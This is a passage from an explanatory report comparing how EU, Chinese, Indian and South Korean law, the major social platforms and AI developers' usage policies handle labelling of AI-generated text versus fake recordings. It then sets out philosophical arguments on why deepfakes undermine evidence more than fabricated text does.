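If the consultancy in the hospital example operated in an EU country, its cloned-voice clip would need an audible notice. Its written post concerns a matter of public interest, so it would need a notice too, unless an employee read it before publication and the firm took editorial responsibility. The Act's wording does not make accuracy a condition of this exemption, though a court might doubt that a firm's check of its own fabrication counts as review. An anonymous post would not qualify, because nobody has accepted responsibility for it. Regulators would also find it hardest to identify anyone to penalise for such a post.

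The exemption therefore suits established publishers, who already have editors and can be sued. When an editor approves an article that a language model drafted, readers see no label, but the text may still contain the provider's hidden watermark, because human review does not release the provider from Article 50(2).

A breach of Article 50 of the EU AI Act can cost a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. California's act sets a penalty of $5,000 for each violation, and each day a violation continues counts as a new one.

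### The Code's special terms for free-form text

The Act sets out aims but not methods, which are in a voluntary code of practice that the Commission published on 10 June 2026. According to the Commission's question-and-answer page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, six independent experts led the drafting, with more than 187 participants and three rounds of consultation. Section 1 of the Code is for providers and Section 2 for deployers.

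The experts concluded that no single technique can currently satisfy all four of the Act's requirements. Providers who sign must therefore generally use at least two layers of marking, typically signed metadata in the file and a watermark in the content. However, Freshfields reports that one layer is enough for a system inside a closed physical product under the maker's technical control, and for free-form text, which cannot carry metadata. The watermark is the only layer for such text, and providers may omit it from passages under 200 tokens.

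That threshold exempts the hospital post and most social media posts, text messages and product reviews, although people use such short texts to spread rumours. It therefore concentrates marking on long texts such as essays, which are least like the fake messages that worry election officials.

The Code also restricts who can look for the mark. For content in general, providers must offer detection that is free in principle, and Freshfields lists regulators, police, news media, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups among those who must always have unlimited free access. But the Portuguese law firm PLMJ reports that the Code reserves less reliable detection methods, such as watermark detection in free-form text, for specialists. A voter could therefore check a suspicious video herself, but to check a long article she would have to ask someone with access, perhaps a fact-checking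 organisation.

The case for the restriction is that wrongly flagging a paragraph amounts to accusing its author of using a machine, and the public might treat a weak statistical signal as proof. But the restriction also means that a text mark gives ordinary readers no direct help.

Another problem is that a passage could have come from any of dozens of systems, each with its own watermark. Signatories must make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027. Freshfields describes four ways to do this, including a shared detection service and a publicly readable "signpost" in the content that shows which detector to use.

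The Code sets procedures for deployers that rely on the exemption for reviewed text. They must name the person who holds editorial responsibility and document the measures that ensure adequate review, but they need not record that anyone reviewed a particular article. An inspector can therefore establish that a newspaper has a review policy, but may find little to show whether an editor read a particular article. An earlier draft would have required publishers to distinguish between "fully AI-generated" and "AI-assisted" material under a common scheme. The final Code drops that requirement, and its three EU icons, including separate ones for generated and modified content, are optional.

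The Commission's guidelines on Article 50, which followed in July 2026, matter for text mainly because they define what counts as standard editing. If a Portuguese author has software translate her own article into German, the marking duty does not apply, but it does if she asks a chatbot to restructure and restyle the article. Readers could not tell from the published German text which had happened.

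The deployers' duties began on 2 August 2026. Providers had to mark the output of new systems from the same day, but had until 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market, which included most of the chatbots that people use. The general duty to mark AI-written text in Europe has therefore only just begun to apply, and there is no record of enforcement yet.

By 18 November the European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories, 103 of them for the providers' section and 219 for the deployers'. Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the providers' section, which commits several of the largest producers of AI text to watermarking it. xAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling AI-Generated Content* (2026) explains that the Act still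 binds them if they offer their systems in the EU, but they must show regulators that their alternative measures are adequate. The signatories of the deployers' section include advertising agencies, the Romanian central bank, the Lithuanian news sites 15min and Delfi, and a group of Greek news sites. The rules on human review will often matter more to the news publishers than the icons, since they need not label text that an editor has approved.

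### China, India and South Korea

China comes closest to treating text like other media. Its Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which the Cyberspace Administration and three other agencies issued in March 2025, took effect that September. They cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes, and require both labels that people can perceive and labels embedded in the file data.

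The visible label applies to services that could confuse the public. An older regulation on "deep synthesis" lists these services, beginning with chatbots and writing tools that imitate a human author. The provider must put a notice or symbol at the start, end or a suitable point in the middle of the text, or display a prominent notice beside it on the screen. If users can download, copy or export the output, the exported file must carry the label too. The hidden mark goes into the file's metadata and identifies the provider and the item. The agencies encourage watermarks in the content itself but do not require them.

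Platforms in China must check the metadata of uploads and apply one of three labels to content that is or may be synthetic. If the metadata identifies an item as synthetic, the platform labels it synthetic. If the metadata is missing, the platform labels the item possibly synthetic when the user has declared the use of AI, and suspected synthetic when the platform itself finds traces of AI. Users must declare synthetic content when they post it, and nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label.

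Under the Chinese rules, pasting a paragraph from a chatbot into a messaging app removes the hidden mark, and the user can easily delete the visible one. A provider may also supply unlabelled output to a user who asks for it, as long as the user has accepted responsibility for labelling and the provider keeps a log for at least six months. The equal treatment of text and other media therefore depends heavily on the honesty of users and the reach of the Chinese state, which can trace accounts to people more easily than American or European regulators can.

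India's rules changed much as California's did. In October 2025 its Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology proposed rules on "synthetically generated information", meaning any information that a computer had created or altered so that it reasonably appeared authentic. India's main internet statute defines information to include text, so the draft covered text written by chatbots. The final rules, in force since 20 February 2026, cover only "audio, visual or audio-visual information" that portrays a person or event in a way that people are likely to mistake for reality.

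The ministry also dropped a proposal that labels fill at least a tenth of the picture or of an audio clip's running time. The final rules still require a prominent label and, where feasible, permanent metadata with a unique identifier. The largest social media services must ask users whether an upload is synthetic and check the answer. The rules exempt the good-faith preparation of documents and presentations but prohibit using AI to create false documents or electronic records. The fake screenshot of the candidate's message could fall under that prohibition because it is a picture, but the post with the same quotation could not.

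South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, sets two levels of duty, as the EU's AI Act does. Companies that offer generative AI must indicate that its output, including text, is AI-generated. The implementing decree lets them choose between a notice that people can perceive and a machine-readable mark, provided that they also tell the user at least once in text or speech. For sound, images and video that are hard to distinguish from reality, the duty is stricter, and companies must disclose the AI origin in a way that users can clearly recognise.

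Both duties fall on businesses that develop AI or build it into their services. A person who copies a Korean chatbot's answer into a forum does not have to disclose under the Act that AI wrote it. The government has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year, so the Korean rules, like the European ones, are untested.

| Jurisdiction | Hidden mark in AI text | Visible label on AI text | Rule for recordings and pictures |
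|---|---|---|---|
| California | None | None | Hidden mark required |
| European Union | Required; under the Code, a watermark in passages over 200 tokens | Only on public-interest text without human review and editorial responsibility | Usually two layers of marking; deepfakes need a label even after review |
| China | Required in file metadata | Required for chatbots and writing services | Much the same as for text |
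| India | None | None | Visible label, and metadata where feasible |
| South Korea | Allowed in place of a visible label, with one notice to the user | Allowed in place of a hidden mark | Realistic fakes need a disclosure that users clearly recognise |

### Duties on providers and duties on users

The survey by Fábrega and colleagues leaves out Asia, and its search ended in January 2025, before California's two rounds of amendments, the EU Code and the Chinese measures. It is still useful on text because most of the American and European bills and laws it covers put the duty to disclose on users of AI tools rather than providers.

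The objection that text is hard to mark applies to the duty on providers but hardly at all to the duty on users. Hiding a durable signal in a paragraph is a real engineering problem for a provider, but a campaign can add "written with AI" to a leaflet as easily as to a photograph. Legislators who leave text out of a user's duty to disclose therefore need some other justification, such as the special standing of recordings as evidence, or the view that people should be free to write without explaining how they did it.

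## Platform labels and AI developers' usage policies

Social networks require users to disclose some AI-generated content as a condition of having an account. These rules apply to people the AI Act does not cover, such as someone who posts a cloned voice for fun. They are no broader than the Act on text, though, since Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X do not require users to declare that AI wrote a post.

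### What users must declare on four platforms

On Facebook, Instagram and Threads, Meta may require users to label photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio that was digitally created or altered. Examples that need a label include a recording of two people talking and a short video with a realistic AI voiceover. Users do not have to label still images, although Meta may label an image itself if its systems detect AI. The company's help page introduces generative AI with the examples of a picture of three brown dogs and a joke in the style of Shakespeare, but none of its later examples of what does or does not need a label is a piece of writing.

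In February 2024, Meta's Oversight Board, which the company set up to review its content decisions, recommended labelling misleading AI-altered media instead of removing it. According to Meta's *Labeling AI Content*, the company began labelling a wider range of video, audio and images that May. The first label, "Made with AI", also appeared on content with only minor AI edits, which surprised its creators. Meta therefore changed the wording to "AI info", according to Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*. For content that AI only modified, the label now appears in the post's menu instead of on the post itself. Labels on text would face the same difficulty, because people also use AI for minor edits to their writing, such as correcting a sentence.

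YouTube explicitly exempts AI-assisted writing from disclosure. As of October 2026, its *Disclosing use of GenAI content* required creators to declare realistic content that makes a real person appear to say or do something they did not, alters footage of a real event or place, or shows a scene that never occurred. They also had to declare AI-generated music if it was the main focus of the video. They did not have to declare using AI for an outline, script, title or captions, which YouTube classed as minor. A presenter could therefore read out a false story written entirely by a chatbot without disclosing it, but would have to declare a realistic synthetic video of a public figure admitting to a theft when they had made no such admission, which is one of YouTube's own examples.

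TikTok's labelling duty has covered "realistic images, audio or video" since 2023 (TikTok, 2023). The current guidelines, dated 24 September 2026, are worded more generally and require clear labels "when AI or editing is used to realistically depict people or scenes", according to *AI-Generated Content Labeling Requirement* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. The word "depict" makes this rule hard to apply to prose, as it does with Florida's election statute. TikTok also forbids AI-generated content "that misleads about matters of public importance", without specifying a medium. A moderator might apply this ban to a false caption, but would first have to know that AI wrote it.

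X did not require users to disclose AI-generated content until March 2026, according to Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators*. The rule applies only to users who earn a share of X's revenue. They lose that income for 90 days if they post an AI-generated video of an armed conflict without disclosing it, and permanently if they do it again. Everyone else may use a voluntary switch, which marks the whole post "as containing synthetically generated content", according to Roboin Blog (2026), a web developer's site about X. The switch also works on text-only posts, and the blog advises people to use it for AI-written text.

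X's *Authenticity* (2025) also bans deceptively fabricated or altered media, labeled or not, if it could cause widespread confusion on public issues, affect public safety or cause serious harm. The ban extends to genuine recordings with false context, including "misstatements or misquotations of what is being said". A post that paired real footage of the candidate at a dinner with text attributing the hospital quotation to her could therefore break the rule, but the quotation alone could not, because the rule applies only to "media".

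| Service | What users must declare | What can trigger an automatic label |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, Instagram, Threads | Realistic video and audio | Industry-standard signals in the file; use of Meta's own AI tools |
| YouTube | Realistic AI content; AI music that is the main focus of a video | C2PA metadata; use of YouTube's own AI tools; YouTube's detection systems |
| TikTok | Realistic depictions of people or scenes | C2PA metadata; TikTok's detection models |
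| X | AI-generated videos of armed conflict, for users who share in revenue | Signals in images, apparently including C2PA metadata |

### What a platform can read in a file and in a post

An AI label can come from the uploader, who ticks a box, or from the platform, which finds evidence of AI in the upload. To find that evidence, platforms rely heavily on signals left by the AI tool. When ChatGPT produces a picture, for example, the file includes signed C2PA metadata that names the tool. When a user uploads the file, the platform's software reads the metadata and adds the label, so nobody has to judge whether the picture looks artificial.

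For a written post, a platform has only the characters the user types or pastes and its own record of the account, time and device. Few posts are long enough for a watermark, and an AI-text classifier would wrongly flag some human writers.

Signals in images are also unreliable. In March 2026 Roboin Blog's *Why is "Made with AI" automatically added to my X posts?* (2026) described uploading one AI-generated image each from ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to X. X labelled only the ChatGPT image, though Gemini also attaches C2PA metadata and a commercial detector rated all three images as AI-made with 99.9 per cent confidence. Three images are too few to establish how X's system works, and other users reported contradictory results. TikTok (2025) acknowledged that labels can disappear when people edit a video elsewhere or upload it again, and announced an invisible watermark that only TikTok can read.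 Platforms still use these signals widely. By late 2025 TikTok had labelled more than 1.3 billion videos, and C2PA has since put the total at over 3 billion pieces of content, counting labels from every method.

The uploader's declaration does not depend on any of this, and X's voluntary switch shows that it works for text. Platforms may also have avoided making it compulsory because they would need a way to catch people who ignore the rule. 404 Media's *X will stop paying people for sharing unlabeled AI generated war footage* reports that X finds undeclared war videos through metadata, other AI signals and Community Notes, the corrections that users write. For a short text, a platform would seldom have evidence against a user who denied using AI, so a compulsory declaration would mostly burden honest users.

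*X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that X's head of brand safety, Michael O'Herlihy, showed examples on 10 November 2026 of new labels that explain how a post used AI. X hopes that users who dispute a label will supply information for training its detection system. That may work for photographers, who can produce the original file, but someone who typed a paragraph straight into the app has no equivalent proof that AI didn't write it.

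Platforms mostly regulate writing through rules about accounts. X's authenticity rules ban bulk unsolicited replies, networks of accounts that post near-identical text, and invented personas used to deceive, whether a person or a machine wrote the text. In July 2026, X spent a day posting live updates on its campaign against chatbot-written spam (Montti, 2026, *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time*). In October, it added a check that tests whether a human runs a suspect profile (Hutchinson, 2026, *X adds liveness check to counter bots*). Such controls can stop one operator from posting the hospital claim from 500 accounts, but they won't stop a real person who posts it once from her own account.

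Instagram has taken a similar approach to invented people. Clarke (2026), in *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real*, reports that the platform will recommend influencer profiles less often if they are AI-generated and do not disclose it.

### Political advertisements

Platforms know more about advertisers than about ordinary users because they verify advertisers, charge them and review their ads before publication. They could therefore ask a campaign how it wrote its ad text and hold it to the answer by contract, but the two largest sellers of online advertising ask only about pictures and sound.

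Since November 2023, Google has required verified election advertisers to disclose synthetic content that "inauthentically depicts real or realistic-looking people or events". Google's *Updates to Political content policy (September 2023)* (2023) limits this rule to "image, video, and audio content". Edits that make no difference to the ad's claims are exempt. Under Google's *Update to our policy on Disclosure requirements for synthetic content (July 2024)* (2024), advertisers tick a box in their campaign settings. Google then adds the notice in some formats, including ads within videos, and advertisers write their own in the rest. Its sample notices cover audio, images and video, with a general one for "altered or synthetic content". The rule doesn't cover the text ads that Google sells beside search results, so a campaign can have a language model write hundreds of versions of one, each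 for a different search, without disclosing it.

Meta's rule for political ads is wider than its rule for ordinary posts because it includes images. Meta's *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics* requires advertisers to disclose a photorealistic image or video, or realistic-sounding audio, that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not, or a realistic event that did not happen. In 2026 Meta narrowed the rule from anything "digitally created or altered" to material made or edited with another company's generative AI tools. An advertiser who fakes a photograph by hand in ordinary editing software no longer has to disclose it under this clause. Minnesota's deepfake law, by contrast, applies whether or not AI was used.

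Since 1 June 2026, under the same revision, Meta has automatically checked the media in political ads for signs of other companies' AI tools. When it finds them, it adds a notice under "About this Ad", which viewers reach through a three-dot menu. Meta also puts the notice in that menu for commercial ads made with its own tools, unless the image includes a photorealistic AI-generated person. In that case the label appears at the top of the ad, next to "Sponsored". The more visible label therefore goes on the images that viewers are most likely to mistake for photos of real people.

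Written political ads still face rules about the sponsor and the message. Every political ad on Meta must carry a verified "Paid for by" line. In the United States, Britain, India and three other countries, an ad may not discourage people from voting or claim victory early, whether in text or video. In the EU, Meta no longer accepts political ads, except notices from election authorities about how to vote or register.

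### The Digital Services Act and the election guidelines

EU law also addresses labelling by the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Services Act requires them to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services, including risks to elections, and Article 35(1)(k) lists labelling as one measure they can use. In *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, Sekwenz (2026) summarises this measure as marking generated or manipulated images, audio or video that closely resemble real people, places or events and falsely appear authentic, and giving users an easy way to indicate such content. The European Commission's 2024 election guidelines recommend marking the same three forms and keeping the label on an item when other users share it on the platform.

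The marking measure does not cover text, but the act still applies to it. A flood of false written posts can be a systemic risk to an election, and a platform would then have to respond, for example by enforcing its spam rules or changing what it recommends. The article does not list labelling AI-written text as a measure, but it does not stop a platform from doing so.

In practice, platforms report labelling synthetic media much less often than removing it. The act requires them to file a "statement of reasons" in a public database when they restrict content. Sekwenz examined the 153 million statements filed under the content type "Synthetic Media" between September 2023 and April 2026. Platforms reported removing content in about 130 million of these statements, demoting it (showing it to fewer people) in 19 million, and labelling it in 1.4 million, less than 1 per cent. Facebook alone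 filed 118 million of the statements.

These figures are a poor measure of how common labels are. Sekwenz notes that they count statements, not separate items, and that a platform may have removed a synthetic item for reasons unrelated to its origin. TikTok's worldwide figure of 1.3 billion labelled videos also suggests that most labels never appear in the database. The figures do show that platforms already routinely remove synthetic media, based on what an item contains and what harm it does. Platforms can remove text on the same grounds without establishing who or what wrote it.

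Google and Meta have both warned against adding more labels. When Google signed the EU's transparency code in July 2026, Massin (2026) wrote in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* that a flood of overlapping labels and disclosures would make it harder for people to get clear context. Reinisch made almost the same complaint for Meta in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*. Neither mentioned text, but the concern would be greatest there because so many people now use AI in their everyday writing.

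### How AI developers restrict voices, faces and words

An AI developer can intervene earlier than a platform because it receives the request before the content exists. Its usage policy is a contract, and the developer can refuse requests that break the policy or close the accounts of users who break it. Developers revise these policies often, so a description of one may soon be out of date.

OpenAI's usage policies of 29 October 2025 contain both kinds of rule. Users may not use "someone's likeness, including their photorealistic image or voice, without their consent" in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. This rule applies to the output and depends on whose face or voice is in it and whether that person agreed. The same policies prohibit "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, or demobilization activities" (demobilization means discouraging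 people from voting). This prohibition applies to content in any form and depends on what the user intends to do with it. In practice, it is the main rule for political text.

Anthropic's policy is mostly of the second kind, as one would expect from a company whose main product, Claude, writes text. It broadly prohibited campaign and lobbying material until 15 September 2025, when a new version replaced this with narrower bans on deceptive political activity and on targeting individual voters. Users may not, for example, create a sham political movement that misrepresents its source or scale, or send voters bulk automated messages that conceal their artificial origin. A volunteer may ask Claude for an ordinary leaflet, even if it reads exactly like one from a sham movement.

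Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy of December 2024 applies to all forms of content. It forbids impersonating a person "without explicit disclosure, in order to deceive", and forbids claiming, also to deceive, that generated content "was created solely by a human". The second ban comes close to a disclosure rule for text, but a person who posts an AI-written paragraph and makes no claim about its author does not clearly break it.

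Companies that generate voices and video have added technical controls to their rules. ElevenLabs, which sells voice cloning, requires customers to have the right to clone a voice. For its most accurate clones, the speaker must read a set text aloud so that its software can compare the reading with the voice being cloned. In early 2024 it introduced "no-go voices", which blocks the cloning of voices of candidates in the American presidential election and the contest for British prime minister. It also offers a classifier that recognises its own audio, and Massin lists it among the companies working with Google on SynthID watermarks.

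These controls are weaker than they appear. Paul Carpenter, the magician whom Kramer paid to make the Biden robocall, told NBC News that he used ElevenLabs to create the voice, and that the job took less than 20 minutes and cost a dollar. In March 2025 Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, found that four of the six voice-cloning services it examined, including ElevenLabs, had no meaningful technical check on consent for their basic cloning. Customers generally only had to tick a box confirming that they had the right to use the voice.

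OpenAI and Meta have treated video and still images differently. When OpenAI launched its video model Sora 2 in September 2025, it blocked depictions of living public figures unless they had uploaded their own likeness, and it put a visible watermark and C2PA metadata on every video. Its image generator was more permissive, since from March 2025 ChatGPT could depict adult public figures unless they opted out. Meta likewise does not require users to declare AI images in ordinary posts, so a developer and a platform have both applied their strictest rules to video and voice.

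Developers have practical reasons for treating voice and text differently. A person's voice is distinctive enough for software to compare, and the developer can ask its owner for consent before generating anything. A sentence has no comparable owner. "The hospital closes in my first year" might appear in a novel, a parody, an accurate news report or a smear, and the developer cannot tell which from the sentence alone. To enforce rules about purpose, developers need other evidence, such as what else the user has asked for, how many versions they requested and where those versions ended up. They examine this evidence when they investigate covert influence campaigns. Google and OpenAI both ban some deceptive uses in any form, so the difference is one of emphasis, but users of text models rarely have to show anyone's consent.

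### The hospital lie on Facebook and at OpenAI

Suppose the consultancy puts all four versions of the lie on Facebook as ordinary posts. It must label the cloned-voice clip and the video as AI-generated, and Meta may penalise it if it does not. It need not label the screenshot, because Meta's disclosure rule does not cover images. If an image generator drew the phone screen and left a signal in the file, Meta may add a label itself, but a forger can avoid this by uploading a photograph of the screen, which has no such signal. The written post needs no label and contains no signal that Meta's systems could detect.

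If the consultancy pays to promote the four versions, each ad must name the sponsor, and the consultancy must disclose the use of AI in the clip and the video. The screenshot needs an AI disclosure only if the forger used AI and Meta regards a picture of a message as a photorealistic image of the candidate "saying" something. If the consultancy instead printed the false quotation above a genuine photograph of her, the ad would contain no synthetic picture or sound. Meta's AI disclosure rule would then not apply, even if a chatbot had written the quotation.

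OpenAI's October 2025 policies bar the consultancy from asking for any of the four. A cloned voice would break the likeness rule because the candidate has not consented, so OpenAI would not need to find out whether she had made the remark. Even if she had promised to close the hospital, a realistic clone of her saying so could mislead people about whether the recording was authentic.

The written post breaks the rule against election interference because it is a lie intended to change votes, but the request may not reveal that. A rival's consultant and a guest who had truly heard the remark could both type, "I was at a donor dinner on Tuesday, help me write a short post about what she told us." ChatGPT would have no record of the dinner to check, so it could either refuse both, including the honest guest, or help both and write the consultant's lie.

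## The case that fake recordings need stricter rules than fake text

Like ChatGPT when the consultant asked it for help, a voter who reads the post about the donor dinner has no record of the dinner, so she can only consider who is making the claim. Philosophers call any claim that people accept on someone's word "testimony", and an anonymous account posting three days before a vote is a poor source of it. With the cloned-voice clip, she seems not to need anyone's word, because she appears to be hearing the candidate directly.

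That difference is the main reason for regulating fake recordings more strictly than fake text. The California Senate Judiciary Committee gave this reason with its phrase "powerful evidence of the truth", and philosophers and legal scholars have developed it further.

### Recordings as a check on witnesses

A witness can report only what she noticed and remembers, and she may lie. A camera records whatever is in front of it, so viewers can see things that the person filming missed, as Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* points out. *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* (Matthews, 2023) describes a common view that videos and photographs therefore provide perceptual evidence, which is closer to seeing an event than to hearing about it and has more authority than testimony.

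In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, Rini (2020) argues that recordings also make testimony more reliable. Sometimes a recording corrects what people have said. Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up, then had to hand over a tape on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry. He resigned within weeks. Recordings can also settle honest disagreements. Witnesses to John F. Kennedy's assassination disagreed about where the shots came from, and investigators used Abraham Zapruder's film to compare their accounts.

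Rini thinks a less visible effect matters more. People who know that someone may have recorded an event have a reason to describe it truthfully, even if no recording ever appears. If 40 guests at the donor dinner had phones, any guest who speaks to a reporter risks being contradicted by another guest's video. Rini limits this claim to public events, since most people do not expect to be recorded at home. She does not measure the effect and says only that she suspects people misreport events less often than before recording became common.

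If Rini is right, convincing fakes harm more people than the ones they fool. Once anybody can plausibly dismiss a genuine recording, witnesses have less reason to be truthful, so spoken and written claims become less reliable too. A flood of fake recordings therefore weakens a means of checking all witnesses, while a false post adds one more unreliable witness. The loss would be greatest for people whose word others tend to discount. Rini's example is Black Americans who have used smartphone videos to prove police brutality to a disbelieving public.

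### How much a video proves when fakes are common

Don Fallis, a philosopher at Northeastern University, reaches a similar conclusion in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020). He argues that deepfakes reduce the amount of information that videos carry to viewers. He uses the philosopher Brian Skyrms's account, in which a signal carries information about an event if it changes the probability that the event happened.

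Suppose that anonymous posts accuse 1,000 candidates of saying something damaging at a private event, and that 100 of the accusations are true. A voter who knows only this should give each accusation a 10 per cent chance of being true. Now suppose a guest releases a genuine video in 20 of the 100 true cases. If a convincing fake takes a film studio weeks to make, forgers might produce one for only one of the 900 false accusations. Voters would then see 21 videos, 20 of them genuine, so an accusation with a video would be true about 95 per cent of the time.

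The general formula is Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence. If *f* is the share of false accusations that come with a fake video, then:

P(true, given a video) = (0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + *f* × 0.9)

Here 0.1 is the share of accusations that are true, 0.9 is the share that are false, and 0.2 is the share of true accusations that come with a genuine video. The last column of the table uses Skyrms's measure of information, the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one.

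| Fake videos among the 900 false accusations | Genuine videos among the 100 true ones | Chance that an accusation with a video is true | Information in the video (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 95% | 3.3 |
| 5 | 20 | 80% | 3.0 |
| 20 | 20 | 50% | 2.3 |
| 60 | 20 | 25% | 1.3 |
| 180 | 20 | 10% | 0 |

In the last row, a fifth of the false accusations come with a video, as do a fifth of the true ones. The video therefore gives the voter no evidence either way, and her estimate returns to 10 per cent. In Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), Fallis said that cheap and easy fakes would make videos "no more evidential, no more probative, than a drawing".

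The calculation assumes that voters cannot tell genuine videos from fakes, but it holds even if nobody believes a fake. If 20 fakes are circulating, a voter who still trusts videos at the old 95 per cent is overconfident, and a voter who knows the true rate has lost evidence she used to have. A voter who believes a genuine video is then right partly by luck. Harris (2022) argues more generally in *Real Fakes* that fakes can deprive people of knowledge even when what they believe is true.

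The written accusations are different. All 1,000 began as anonymous posts, so a post alone never raised the probability that an accusation was true above 10 per cent. A language model can write more of these posts, but that makes a bare accusation only slightly less informative, because anyone could always make one up easily.

Labelling rules can therefore do more against fake video than against fake text. If 60 fake videos are circulating alongside 20 real ones, a given video has a 25 per cent chance of showing a real event. If labels expose nine in ten of the fakes, six remain undetected, and the chance that an unlabelled video is real rises to 77 per cent. Labels on AI-written accusations would help much less, because a liar can type the accusation himself. The gain for video depends on the fakes being labelled, though, and a forger trying to swing an election is unlikely to add a label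 voluntarily.

### False proof and the liar's dividend

*Deep Fakes* (2019), by the American law professors Chesney and Citron, describes how Russian operatives invented written stories about a chemical disaster in Louisiana and an Ebola outbreak in Atlanta. The stories did limited harm because they had no evidence behind them and people could easily check the facts. Chesney and Citron ask readers to imagine the Ebola story with a fake recording of the head of the federal disease-control agency describing the outbreak and calling for a cover-up.

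Brown (2026), in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that platforms have good reason to write new rules for realistic fakes because such material used to be rare. Until recently, he writes, most people who thought that Donald Trump served Chinese interests could only say so, but now anyone can support the claim with realistic invented footage. Brown is replying to the philosophers Fisher, Howard and Kira, who think platforms should apply the same policies to harmful content however it was made, and he broadly agrees with them.

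Fakes also help people who want to deny something true. A person caught on a genuine recording can more plausibly call it a fake when the public knows that voices are easy to imitate. Chesney and Citron call this advantage the "liar's dividend" and note that it grows as people learn about deepfakes. Suppose the candidate really did promise her donors to close the hospital, and a guest filmed her. If 60 fake and 20 genuine videos were circulating, she could truthfully tell voters that three in four such videos are fake.

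Opponents of the person in a video can exploit the same doubt. In late 2018, Ali Bongo, the president of Gabon, appeared in a video after a stroke had kept him out of public view for months. Some opponents claimed that a machine had generated the video. Rini thinks it was probably genuine but reports that the accusation contributed to a failed coup.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff extended the liar's dividend to text, writing that people would use scepticism about fake "images, video, and text" to challenge real content. A politician confronted with a leaked email can say that a chatbot wrote it. But she could always have said that somebody else typed it, so AI helps her less in denying an email than in denying a recording of her voice.

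### The claim to one's own face and voice

Unlike the earlier arguments, the argument from likeness doesn't depend on how much viewers trust recordings, because a cloned voice uses something that belongs to the candidate whether or not anyone believes the clip. In January 2018 a Reddit user asked for a fake sex video of the Chechen leader Ramzan Kadyrov, whose forces had reportedly killed gay people. According to Rini, the user expected that "everyone will know it's fake, but his reputation will be done". Nobody seems to have made the video.

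California's older study statute reflects this concern with consent, defining a deepfake partly as a depiction of people appearing to say or do things "without their consent". Other American law protects a person's likeness only in part. The right of publicity lets people sue over the use of their likeness, but Chesney and Citron explain that it generally covers only uses for commercial gain, and that courts often dismiss claims when the subject is newsworthy. Copyright in a photograph belongs to whoever took it, so it helps the person pictured mainly if she took the picture herself.

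A false quotation uses the candidate's name, which anyone discussing her has to use, but her critics do not need a copy of her voice. The difference is smaller when a forger sends an email in her name, because that impersonates her too. Chesney and Citron object that lies about who is speaking prevent listeners from judging how far to believe what they hear, and their objection also applies to the email.

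Likeness also doesn't explain many existing rules. It supports requiring consent rather than labels, because a label tells listeners that the voice is a clone but gives the speaker no control over it. A consent rule would also cover openly satirical videos such as Kohls's mock Harris advertisement. Likeness gives no reason to regulate a fake video of the county hospital on fire with nobody recognisable in it, although the EU's definition of a deepfake covers places and events.

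### Photographs and the people who vouch for them

People have faked photographs for more than a century. In 1920 Arthur Conan Doyle, the creator of Sherlock Holmes, vouched for pictures of fairies that two girls had taken in Yorkshire. The girls admitted 60 years later that they had posed cardboard drawings. Stalin's retouchers removed disgraced officials from official photographs. Public life continued despite such fakes, which suggests that people have long judged pictures partly by their source.

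Cheng (2026), in *Deepfakes, Photographs, and Trust in Evidence*, describes how American courts decide whether to admit photographs. Judges traditionally treated a photograph like a diagram that illustrated a witness's testimony, and the witness had to confirm that it fairly showed what she was describing. Security cameras often filmed events that nobody had seen, so courts also began to admit images if the process that made them was shown to be reliable, under the "silent witness" theory. Cheng expects jurors to trust recordings less if deepfakes become common and to rely more on whoever presents them, so he sees no need for new rules of evidence.

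But Cheng's history partly supports stricter treatment. He thinks the courts' old theory was backwards, because in practice the picture made the witness believable. His confidence in the existing rules also depends on trials, where the other side can cross-examine witnesses and call experts. A voter who hears the clip three days before an election has no such help. Cheng also worries about a return to relying on witnesses, since jurors may distrust people from marginalised groups.

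Rini thinks fake video may do more damage than fake photographs did, partly because moving images and sound grip people more. AI can also mass-produce fake videos as cheaply as fake news articles, and it can supply more fakes when doubters ask for corroboration. In 2016 Donald Trump's campaign denied that its manager, Corey Lewandowski, had grabbed a reporter, and said no camera had captured it. Journalists then found two videos from different angles, which were persuasive because nobody could have faked both so quickly.

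Her last reason best explains why faked photographs did not destroy public trust. People could check a doubtful photograph against video. When a picture in 2019 seemed to show Joe Biden sucking his wife's finger at a rally, a journalist looked for footage of the moment. There is no comparable way to check a doubtful video. This gives some support to Meta's practice of requiring users to declare realistic video and audio but not still images.

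Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, disputes both Fallis's and Rini's predictions. He doubts that deepfakes are well suited to making believable political misinformation, and argues that their power to do major harm depends heavily on conditions, especially in countries with sophisticated news media. A case that Chesney and Citron describe only partly supports his view. In 2018 someone altered a picture of Emma González, a survivor of the Parkland school shooting, to show her tearing up the US Constitution instead of a shooting target. The harm was limited because the original was easy to find, the fake was of poor quality, and journalists exposed it, but many people still believed it.

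### Whether the reason lasts

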